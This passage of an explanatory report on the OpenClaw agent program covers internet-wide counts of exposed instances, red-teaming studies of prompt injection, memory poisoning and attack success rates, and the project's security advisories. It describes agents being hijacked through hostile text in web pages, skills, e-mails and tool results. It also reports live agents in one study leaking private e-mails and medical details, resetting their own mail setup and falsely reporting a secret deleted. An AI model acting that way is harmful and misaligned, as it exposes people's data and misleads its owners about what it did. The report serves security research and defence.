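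The command also has little information about the program's surroundings and cannot determine whether the connected mailbox holds shopping receipts or patient records. A clean report does not rule out an unknown flaw in the code or a false note in the agent's memory. Because the command runs on the machine it is checking, an attacker who already controls that machine could alter the result.

The command also has difficulty establishing from inside whether strangers can reach the Gateway. The Gateway may be set to accept connections only from its own machine while a proxy on that machine forwards traffic from the internet. To find out, someone has to try to connect from outside.

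### How a scan recognises an agent

A scanning service sends a connection request to every public internet address, usually on one or a few ports. A port is a numbered entry point on a machine, and OpenClaw's default is 18789. If something answers, the scanner requests the first page and checks it for a fingerprint, a feature that distinguishes one program from others. The scanner does not need to log in, and it sends no instructions to the agent.

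The simplest way to identify an instance in a scan is by the title of its control panel, the web page where the owner manages the agent. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 instances this way on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search covered titles containing the names Clawdbot and Moltbot but not OpenClaw, a name that was only a day or two old.

SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, also used the small icon that a browser shows beside the page title to find instances. According to Techzine, the company's first search, by title, found 24,034 instances. By the end of the investigation, its icon search had confirmed 40,214, of which 23,505 had an active control panel. The change of method accounts for much of the increase, but the number of instances was also growing at the time.

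OpenClaw can use multicast DNS, a system that lets devices on a local network find each other, and some servers also answer these requests from the internet. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* found 1,487 hosts this way between 26 and 28 January. Their responses included the machine's name and the location of files on its disk. Only 88 of the hosts had a control panel that outsiders could open, while a separate search for panels found 635.

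All these methods miss installations on a private network or behind a firewall or relay service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which covers servers that connect models to tools, reports the same gap in its data, which came from the search engines Shodan and FOFA. The gap may be large for OpenClaw, since Censys notes that many operators reportedly use Cloudflare's relay service and that nobody has published a reliable count of them.

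### Why the counts disagree

Other counts came from search engines that store the results of earlier scans. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) found 24,478 servers in Shodan by early February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) obtained a count of 63,070 from Censys at the end of March. The largest figure comes from a public list described in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which also promotes a commercial service for running agents.

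| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26–28 January | 1,487 | Hosts that announced the program through multicast DNS |
| Modat | 26–28 January | 635 | Control panels open to the internet |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with one of the two older titles |
| Cyera | 4 February | 24,478 | Distinct servers in Shodan, under any of the three names |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances seen on port 18789 on any day in the period |
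| Techzine, on SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214 | Instances identified by icon |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances in Censys that had answered a recent scan, on four ports |
| Cyera | May | About 65,000 | Public servers in Shodan |
| Cyera | May | About 180,000 | Public servers in ZoomEye, another search engine |
| fanweixiao | Not given | 605,904 | Instances on a public list |

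Cyera gives the two figures for May side by side. Adding them gives 245,000, but that total presumably counts many servers twice because they appear in both search engines. One figure is nearly three times the other, so the choice of search engine can affect the count as much as months of growth.

Much of the difference between the early counts comes from their dates, since the program was spreading quickly. Reports of SecurityScorecard's research also give different totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, HEAL Security reports 42,900 addresses, and CyberDesserts puts the company's February peak at 135,000. The company updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so journalists who looked at different times probably copied different numbers.

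A cumulative count also grows even when the number of agents online does not. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware, for a year. About 775 addresses entered the exposed population each day and 761 left it. At that rate, the number online would grow by roughly 400 in a month, while a cumulative list could gain up to 23,000 addresses. More than a quarter of the addresses in the study appeared on only one day. Cruz's total of more than 30,000 is cumulative, so fewer instances than that were online on a typical day.

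These differences make trends hard to identify. CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell by 53 per cent in six weeks, from 135,000 to 63,070, and credits the warnings that operators had received. But the first figure comes from SecurityScorecard and the second from Censys, which searched only four ports, whereas Modat had found control panels on a wide range of ports. Censys' own figures rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March. These are not directly comparable either, because the fingerprint had changed, but they provide no evidence of a fall.

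Scan counts probably include some decoys, which researchers set up to watch attackers. Decoys imitate the real program, so a good one will pass a test based on title or icon. Modat identified one because it had 25 open ports. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the Gateway.

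In the first days of the excitement, people widely shared a world map that supposedly showed exposed instances. Cruz thought it looked implausible, and it turned out to show terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Reachable and exploitable

If a scanner receives OpenClaw's login page, strangers can reach that installation, but whether they can control it depends on the password or token and on the installed version. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach still required a token. Cyera's results are harder to interpret because it reports that the vast majority of servers allowed access to the control panel, then adds that most of them "weren't online", perhaps because Shodan's records were out of date.

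Jamieson O'Reilly manually checked several dozen installations and found eight completely open. His check was much smaller than the large counts but more detailed. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, the open ones made up 13 to 22 per cent. Nothing suggests that he drew a random sample, so multiplying this share by one of the large counts would not give a sound estimate of how many agents were open. His check does establish that some owners had left their agents entirely unprotected, which a count of login pages cannot show.

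Cruz explains how an owner can expose OpenClaw's Gateway by accident. During installation, the owner chooses which network interfaces the Gateway listens on. An owner who wants to use the agent from anywhere may choose all of them, but the control panel then refuses the connection because it is not encrypted. To get around this, some owners put a proxy in front of the Gateway, which can remove the login. Others turn on a setting that skips the check on the connecting device, leaving only the token to protect the Gateway. When Cruz tested it, OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

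SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default settings, stating that they make it listen on all network interfaces. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an unofficial critique based on the source code, objects that this is true of the Docker set-up but not of a normal installation, which matches the project's documentation. The critique also dismisses other claims because they do not apply to the current code, but this is less convincing because most of the exposed machines were not running that code.

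Estimates of how many instances an attacker could exploit are even less consistent than the counts. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing SecurityScorecard's research, reports that 63 per cent of deployments were exploitable and that 12,812 instances were vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 per cent. Neither percentage follows from the published totals, since 12,812 is 32 per cent of the company's 40,214 instances, or 45 per cent of its 28,663 addresses. Li and colleagues, citing other reports, give a much lower ratio of more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances among more than 500,000 on the internet.

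An old version number is also weak evidence that an attacker can get in through the exposed port. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-25253, one of the flaws SecurityScorecard cited, only if the owner opens a crafted link. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warns that the flaw affects even a Gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine, which no internet-wide scan would find.

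Scans can also find exposed data outside the control panel. Modat found web servers with open folders containing identity files for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, which a stranger could use to impersonate the agent. The owners would have to remove those files and replace the credentials, since updating OpenClaw would do neither.

The owners are difficult to identify because most instances run on rented servers. Cyera linked one to a US government organisation and others to at least two American companies worth more than 20 billion dollars each, but could attribute only a small fraction of the total with confidence. A company that scans only its own registered addresses will miss an employee's agent on a personal cloud account, even if that agent can read company mail.

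### How fast operators install patches

Researchers could roughly estimate how many instances had been updated because the control panel shows the project's name at the time that version was released. In SecurityScorecard's February data, as summarised in the critique, 39.5 per cent of instances still showed the name Clawdbot, 38.5 per cent showed Moltbot, and only 22 per cent showed OpenClaw, which the project had adopted about ten days earlier. At least 78 per cent therefore lacked the fixes in version 2026.1.29, including the one for CVE-2026-25253. The true share was probably higher, since some of the OpenClaw instances may also have been out of date. However, if the total included machines that had already gone offline, the older names would be overrepresented.

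In Cruz's daily scans, the number of Clawdbot instances fell after the renaming, as he expected, but the number of Moltbot instances kept rising. People were apparently still installing a version that the project had replaced, and Cruz could not find out why. The older versions could run without authentication. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option, but it seems to have returned, because the current audit command warns about it.

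These figures come from the first weeks of a surge of interest, when many people were trying the program for the first time. They also cover only exposed installations, whose owners may be less careful than others. A better measurement would follow the same installations after each release and record how long each took to update.

The study of Ollama followed a comparable population of servers for a year and found that few were upgraded in place. Old servers disappeared and new ones replaced them, often running old software, and the most common version over the year was a release from 2024. If OpenClaw's operators behave similarly, a falling share of vulnerable versions may mainly mean that people have abandoned old installations, while the old installations still running remain unpatched.

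*Ollama in the Wild* suggests that hosting companies could help, since a few of them host much of the exposed Ollama population. Exposed OpenClaw instances are also concentrated, with Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosting about half of them in the March data that CyberDesserts examined. If these companies offer ready-made installations, keeping those up to date would at least let new operators start with a patched version.

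## Red-teaming agents with hostile instructions

Red-teaming measures how often a model obeys hostile text, which it can do even when the agent's code has no bugs and its settings are safe. Testers give a working agent hostile text and record whether it then does something harmful. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates for OpenClaw range from about 5 per cent to more than 80 per cent, largely because testers used different models and defined success differently.

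### The parts of a test

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, define an attack task by five parts. If the owner of a home server asks her agent to summarise a web page, they might be:

- Scenario: her request, the tools the agent can use, and what it already has in memory.
- Channel: the place where the attacker can put text, in this case the web page.
- Budget: the number of exchanges the test allows.
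- Goal: what the attacker wants, such as a copy of a private file.
- Success rule: the evidence that the attacker got it.

How much access an attacker needs depends on the channel. Attacking the agent directly requires permission to message it, but an attacker can place hostile instructions on a public web page without that permission.

Testers plant harmless marker strings in place of real secrets so that a program can search for them in the log. *From Assistant to Double Agent* counts an attack as successful if a marker appears in the agent's reply, a tool call or a tool's result. An attack also succeeds if the agent makes a tool call that the scenario forbids, or if harm occurs after the attacker has stopped sending text. This definition of success is broad, since it includes cases where a secret has reached the model through a tool's result but has not yet reached the attacker.

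The testers also have to keep the model, the version of the agent software and its permissions constant, because a change in any of them can change the result. *HarnessSafe* (2026) measures each combination of model and software separately, using the most permissive settings it supports, so an operator with stricter settings might see lower rates. Other papers record less about their setup. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw "from the main development branch", which changes hundreds of times a day, so nobody can now tell exactly which code was tested.

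### Judging success

The measured success rate of attacks can depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded according to a language model judge, and 15.4 per cent according to a rule-based check of the same runs.

Judges probably disagree mostly about attacks that partly work. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of another agent program, each scored by two judges. The judges counted similar numbers of full successes, 819 and 772, but one counted 298 partial successes and the other 1,060. The attack therefore had some effect in 7.6 per cent of runs by one judge's scores and 12.6 per cent by the other's.

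Testers also need to check whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 8.4 per cent, but its score on the users' own tasks fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent when attacks were present. The attack success rate does not count this drop, which would benefit an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work.

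Some attacks work in two stages, and a reported success rate may cover only one of them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes tests in which hostile text first had to enter OpenClaw's stored files and then cause harm in a later task. Depending on the model, the agent accepted false entries in its stored knowledge in 87.5 to 100 per cent of attempts. The chance of harm is the chance of planting the text multiplied by the chance that the planted text works. If those chances were 90 and 50 per cent, the whole attack would succeed 45 per cent of the time.

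### Two early tests of OpenClaw

*From Assistant to Double Agent*, published in February 2026, used 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including skills for messaging, payments and data export. The researchers put hostile text in the result of the agent's first tool call and counted a success if the agent then called the skill the attacker had chosen. Their strongest attack, which combined several ways of disguising or reinforcing the instruction, succeeded in 66.8 per cent of attempts with the model Llama-3.1-70B, 61.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 52.7 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B.

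Marking off outside text with delimiters roughly halved these rates, and surrounding the prompt with protective text cut them to between 17 and 22 per cent. OpenClaw applies a similar principle when it marks web content as untrusted. The agent called some tool in at least 93.8 per cent of runs, with or without a defence, so the attacks mostly changed which tool it used.

In the same paper, attempts to alter the agent's long-term memory through direct messages succeeded in 60 to 72 per cent of cases without a defence and in 17 to 20 per cent with a preventive instruction in the prompt.

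The paper gives the number of trials for each setting only as "N", so readers cannot work out a margin of error for these figures. The attacks also followed five fixed templates, whereas an attacker who knew about the delimiters could write text to get round them.

Shan and colleagues tested OpenClaw on 47 hostile scenarios with six newer models. They then repeated the tests with an approval layer that inspects each tool call and holds risky ones until a person approves them.

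| Model | Blocked by the model and OpenClaw alone | Blocked with the approval layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The software was the same throughout, so the gap of 66 percentage points between the best and worst models is good evidence that the choice of model matters. It is weaker evidence about hijacking, because only one of the 47 scenarios hid instructions in a file the agent had been asked to summarise. Nearly all the others gave the request directly to the agent, and some were as mild as asking which operating system the machine runs. OpenClaw's maintainers would see nothing wrong with an agent answering that question for its owner.

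In the one hidden-instruction scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused the instruction both with and without the approval layer. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 carried it out in both runs, and GPT-5.3 Codex behaved differently between them. The approval layer therefore missed the attack with three of the models, though one scenario is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The paper reports that agents blocked only 17 per cent of attempts to escape the sandbox. That average covers three scenarios and six models, so it represents about 3 blocks in 18 attempts. The "sandbox" was a folder, and in the baseline runs the testers logged commands that reached outside it but did not block them. The result suggests that models rarely refuse to read a file outside the folder. It does not apply to OpenClaw's Docker sandbox, which is supposed to stop the command whether or not the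 model refuses.

The benefit of the approval layer is uncertain too. It caught eight more attacks with GPT-5.3 Codex but only one more with DeepSeek V3.2, although DeepSeek had let far more through without it. This is odd because a filter that inspects commands should catch more when more attacks reach it. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the result. Shan and colleagues leave tests with human approvers to future work. An owner who approves most requests out of habit would get less protection than the table suggests.

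### Separating the model from the software

To measure the effect of the software, testers have to keep the model fixed and change the program around it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for one pair of the six programs they compared in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They ran the model Kimi K2.5 in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a Moonshot AI service built on OpenClaw. Of 205 attacks, 50 succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw. When OpenClaw ran GPT-5.4 mini instead, 40 attacks succeeded.

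In this study the software made more difference than the model. A gap of 10 in 205 could easily be chance, but a gap of 34 probably is not. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the larger gap to KimiClaw's closer integration of tools and looser runtime controls. That is plausible, since KimiClaw adds a web terminal and file transfer. It also adds a filter that rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, though this evidently did not offset the other differences. However, they did not test any of these features separately, and differences between the test machines could have contributed.

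The other four programs ranged from 16 to 55 per cent. Several ran on different models, so their ranking cannot show which software is safer. As in the work of Shan and colleagues, many of the test cases were ordinary administrative commands that an attacker might find useful, such as listing network connections.

*ClawSafety* (2026) covers OpenClaw and Nanobot, another agent program of this type. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases in OpenClaw and 48.6 per cent in Nanobot. In OpenClaw, attacks on this model succeeded most often when the hostile text was in skills (55 per cent), followed by e-mails (45 per cent) and web pages (20 per cent). In Nanobot, attacks through e-mail succeeded more often than attacks through skills.

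*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) has newer figures for the same two programs. An attack succeeds if it plants lasting hostile text in one of the agent's instruction or memory files or in a skill. For each combination of model and program, there were 30 cases for each of five places, or 150 in total.

| Study | Model | Attack success in OpenClaw | Attack success in the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
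| Wang, Gao and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 41.0% (KimiClaw) |
| *ClawSafety* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 48.6% (Nanobot) |
| *AutoRedClaw* | GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 52.7% (Nanobot) |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 56.7% (Nanobot) |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 69.3% (Nanobot) |
| *AutoRedClaw* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 78.0% (Nanobot) |

Attack success rates from different studies are not comparable, because the attacks and the rules for counting success differ. The rates within *AutoRedClaw* are comparable, and they show that neither program is safer overall. GPT-5.4 was easier to attack in OpenClaw, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was easier to attack in Nanobot. Operators therefore need to test the specific combination of model and program, because they cannot work out its rate from tests of the model in another program and the program with another model.

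*HarnessSafe*, from August 2026, reports much lower rates across 328 cases about hostile text that persists in memory, skills and similar places. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 5.20 per cent of cases in OpenClaw, 3.96 per cent in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI and 16.93 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. These rates are conditional, and the benchmark leaves out workflows that a program does not support, so each figure may be based on different cases. Hermes Agent had a rate of 10.81 per cent, but it ran on a different model, Kimi K3, so the figure does not show whether it is less safe than OpenClaw.

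Sometimes researchers can trace a difference between agents to a particular design decision. *ClawsBench* (2026) measures how often agents take unsafe actions during simulated office work. In the full set-up, the rates of unsafe actions for OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex were within 3 percentage points of one another. Google's Gemini CLI was the outlier, and the researchers found the reason in its source code. Its safety mechanism fails open, meaning that an action can go ahead when the safety check does not work.

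Hardening the software also has limits. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports success rates of 20 to 70 per cent for 406 attack tasks on three platforms with five models. Stricter Gateway settings reduced the rate for a weak model from 70 to 22 per cent, partly by removing features that the attacks relied on. For a strong model, the same settings could make no difference or raise the rate, because information that could no longer leak by one route leaked by another.

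### From one attempt to many

Suppose testers record 12 successes in 200 attempts. The attack success rate is 12 / 200, or 6 per cent, and each attempt has a 94 per cent chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row all fail is 0.94 multiplied by itself 20 times:

chance of at least one success in 20 attempts = 1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71 per cent

An agent that resists 94 per cent of attacks would therefore probably fail at least once if an attacker sent it 20 e-mails. This estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. With 200 test attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from about 3.5 to 10 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could be anywhere from about 51 to 88 per cent.

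Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent attempts all failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 3/n. For 200 failed attempts, that is 1.5 per cent, which would give an attacker a 26 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries.

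The rule matters most for small categories within a benchmark. KimiClaw resisted all 15 attempts to send data out, and Wang, Gao and colleagues credit it with strong protection against leaks. But 15 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20 per cent for such attacks. OpenClaw, with the same model, let 3 of the 15 through, or 20 per cent, so the test was too small to show that KimiClaw was any better at preventing leaks.

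Repeated attempts are often not independent because attacks differ in how well they work. The 12 successes in 200 could come from 200 attacks that each work 6 per cent of the time, or from 12 that always work and 188 that never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeated a randomly chosen attack 20 times would still succeed only 6 per cent of the time. Testers can tell these cases apart by running each attack repeatedly, but many benchmarks, including *HarnessSafe*, run each one only once.

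*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI), measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each task, the average chance of at least one success rose to 80 per cent. It would have been almost 100 per cent if every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success. Some tasks were therefore evidently much harder than others, and repetition did little to raise the success rate of the hardest.

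An attacker who resends exactly the same text is also less likely to succeed at least once than one who makes independent attempts. In an experiment in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 93.6 per cent if the attacker resent one prompt, compared with over 99 per cent if the attempts were independent. The experiment used a very small model and only 24 samples for each setting, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models.

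Real attackers can reword a failed message based on the agent's reply instead of resending it, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But an owner may notice the failed attempts and block the sender. Estimating the chance of success over repeated attempts by multiplying out a benchmark's per-attempt rate accounts for neither effect.

### Attacks written for the target

CAISI's tests also show how much an attack's success rate depends on the effort put into it. The testers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated workplaces, travel bookings, chat channels and bank accounts, to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workplace tasks and testing them on the rest. The best new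 attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time in those tests, and the new attacks also worked well in the other three settings.

Someone who read only the first result would have thought the agent fairly safe. Models can become resistant to known attacks without becoming resistant to new ones, so a low attack success rate on an old benchmark is weak evidence of safety. The success rates that *From Assistant to Double Agent* reports with defenses on probably also understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

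CAISI recommends looking at the results for each malicious task as well as the average. The average gives its five tasks equal weight, though they ranged from sending an outsider a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. One of the most worrying tasks, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, had a high success rate and serious consequences.

Competitions bring in more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. This doesn't show that the models fail often, because each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Over that many independent attempts, even a model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing each time would almost certainly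 fail at least once.

The number of successful attacks people found varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but not the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which model an OpenClaw user has chosen could therefore develop an attack on a resistant model and have a fair chance of it working on the others.

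### Two weeks with live agents

These benchmarks and the competition all give the attacker a predetermined goal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left the goals open. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had e-mail accounts, persistent memory, access to a Discord chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to them and trying to make them misbehave.

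In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a fictional password in confidence and later asked it to delete the e-mail that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail. After further requests, and after asking her to confirm, it reset its whole local e-mail setup, which cut off its own access. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the provider's website. A test that relied on the agent's account would have recorded the wrong outcome.

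Another researcher got an agent to hand over a list of 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with him, by describing an urgent technical problem. When he asked for the contents, the agent returned the text of nine unrelated messages. A different agent refused to give out a social security number mentioned in an e-mail, but when asked for the full e-mail, it supplied everything, including that number, a bank account number and medical details.

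Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such cases, which also include impersonation of an owner, tasks that wasted computing resources, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. They also report failed attacks, in which agents recognised a hostile broadcast instruction as a policy violation, refused to help forge e-mails and resisted some attempts at manipulation. The successful requests tended to look like ordinary work. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, agents likewise rejected openly suspicious attacks more reliably than they handled risks built into normal work.

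The exercise cannot provide an attack success rate because Shapira and colleagues did not count every attempt. They wanted to establish that serious failures occur in realistic use, which takes only one example of each. Their cases cannot show whether Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 was safer, because different people tried different things on the two sets of agents. The team also upgraded OpenClaw partway through.

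The agents in these cases had no restrictions on their tools, and people other than the owner could talk to them freely. OpenClaw's maintainers advise against this set-up and would probably close many of the cases as expected behaviour. But people do put agents in group chats and connect them to mailboxes that anyone can write to, and for those operators the cases are a more realistic warning than a benchmark score.

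Open-ended exercises are good at finding failures that nobody thought to script. For example, a benchmark is unlikely to include an agent disabling its own e-mail as an attacker's goal. Benchmarks are better for comparisons because testers can run the same cases on two models or two versions. Testers can combine the two by turning each failure found in a live exercise into a scripted case and running it after every update.

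### What red-teaming misses

Red-teamers who test the model's behaviour will find few ordinary flaws in the code. Shan and colleagues explicitly excluded software vulnerabilities, and *From Assistant to Double Agent* leaves out attacks on the operating system and changes to the agent's code. Neither test would have revealed the flaw that let a malicious web page guess the Gateway's password, because exploiting it did not require the model to follow any instructions.

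An unsafe installation can also make the model's resistance to hostile instructions irrelevant. Testers normally use a clean, isolated machine and an attacker who can only supply text, so their results do not cover a Gateway that an operator has left open to the internet.

Finally, results go out of date when people change models. The three models in *From Assistant to Double Agent* were already old when the paper appeared. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes attacks that used hostile text to interfere with models writing compliance documents, a simpler job than running an agent. The attacks succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three older models, and 10.7 per cent of the time against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. The early OpenClaw figures probably overstate the risk for someone using a leading model today, but not for someone who still runs Qwen2.5-7B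 on a home server to keep messages private.

A newer or more capable model is not always safer. In *LiveClawBench*, Kimi K2.7-Code was the best at completing tasks but scored 51.3 on safety, below GLM-5.1's 59.5, and capable agents often caused harm by doing more than the user had asked. Providers can also update a model when the operator has changed nothing, so even a test of the operator's exact set-up has to be repeated.

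## What published advisories show

OpenClaw has published hundreds of advisories. An advisory usually records a flaw that someone found through an audit, a scan or their own reading of the code, and that the maintainers accepted. Few of the failures that red-teamers find become advisories, because the maintainers close reports that show only that someone manipulated the model. The advisories are the best public evidence of flaws in OpenClaw's code, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the program is to use.

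### From a private report to a CVE record

A researcher normally reports a flaw privately, in a draft advisory on GitHub, but some reports come through an intermediary. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists an OpenClaw flaw that was reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports from researchers and passes them to developers. The flaw let a logged-in attacker read files outside the permitted folder.

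The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability and how urgent it is. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger writes that the maintainers used to stop all other work when a report arrived so they could reproduce the flaw, fix it and release a new version. This was manageable five times a year, but not fifteen times a day. The security policy became their triage tool because it gave them written rules to cite when they closed a report.

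GitHub showed 1,309 reports for the period from 10 January to 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day.

| Outcome by 30 April | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published as an advisory | 535 | 41% |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 57% |
| Neither | 28 | 2% |

The maintainers published 13 per cent of the reports labelled critical, compared with 43 per cent of all others. Re-rating may explain part of the gap. A valid report no longer counts as critical if the maintainers lower its severity before publishing it, while a rejected report may keep the label its author chose.

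The maintainers reached these verdicts themselves, and outsiders cannot read the closed reports to check them. Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include complaints that plugins run code and that someone who already holds the access token can do harm. Closing those seems reasonable, but a few examples picked by the program's creator are weak evidence about the other 700 or so.

OpenClaw does not report duplicates separately. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, about 1,654 of 37,966 findings, or 4.4 per cent, were duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The share may grow as more people use similar models to check the same code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, who have seen researchers independently find flaws that AI tools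 had already identified in several cases. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

The maintainers publish an advisory once a fix is available. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that they released the fix for CVE-2026-25253, which exposed the Gateway's token, on 30 January, and that Steinberger wrote the advisory. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst received credit for discovering the flaw.

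A numbering authority, an organisation permitted to issue CVE numbers, assigns the number. VulnCheck does this for many OpenClaw flaws, and its record for CVE-2026-28464, as copied by GCVE, links to the maintainers' advisory. The authority usually supplies a CVSS score too. The American national database may add its own, but it may not have done so by the time attackers exploit the flaw. When the US government warned in March 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw in n8n, the only score in the record was GitHub's 9.9, according to Chofield in *CISA flags actively exploited n8n RCE flaw as KEV entry*.

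Public records and assessments of a vulnerability can appear weeks after the fix. CVE-2026-41404 affected Gateways that rely on a proxy to log users in. The program did not remove all the permissions a connecting client had claimed for itself, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.31, but VulnCheck published the CVE record only on 28 April, according to GCVE. A day later, about four weeks after the fix, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its assessment that the flaw had no known exploitation, was hard to automate, and would give a successful attacker full control.

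### The study of 470 advisories

In the largest analysis of these records, Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They describe three waves, with 73 advisories up to 16 February, 150 in the rest of February, and 247 from March to mid-April. The last wave was the largest only because it lasted longest. It averaged about five advisories a day, compared with more than twelve a day in late February, when new reports arrived while the maintainers were still merging fixes for earlier ones.

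The study describes the first 73 advisories as the result of a coordinated audit. That description is probably too simple, because AISLE, which found some of the flaws, credited most of them to other people.

Suwansathit and colleagues assign each advisory to one of ten attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can interact with the program. They also give each surface's share of the 190 advisories in an earlier snapshot from February.

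| Attack surface | What it covers | Share in February | Advisories by mid-April | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, logins and permissions | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Sender checks and webhooks in the messaging adapters | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Lists of permitted commands and approvals | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | File, browser and command tools | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
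| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Installing and loading add-ons | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | Everything the model reads during a session | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system | The machine's files, shell and network | 0% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the outside model | 0% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Other agents | Messages between cooperating agents | 0% | 1 | 0.2% |

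The Gateway and the channels account for just over half of all advisories. The Gateway also had the most advisories rated high or critical, with 47 high and 7 critical, or 45 per cent of its total. The sandbox had far fewer advisories, but 41 per cent of them were high or critical. Command policy gained 31 advisories but fell from first place to third because the Gateway and the channels each gained more than 80. Its smaller share doesn't mean that the maintainers had solved the problem.

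The study also divides an attack into six stages:

1. Initial access: hostile material enters through a message, a skill or another source.
2. Context manipulation: that material changes what the model tries to do.
3. Execution: the agent makes a tool call it would not otherwise have made.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains a password or token.
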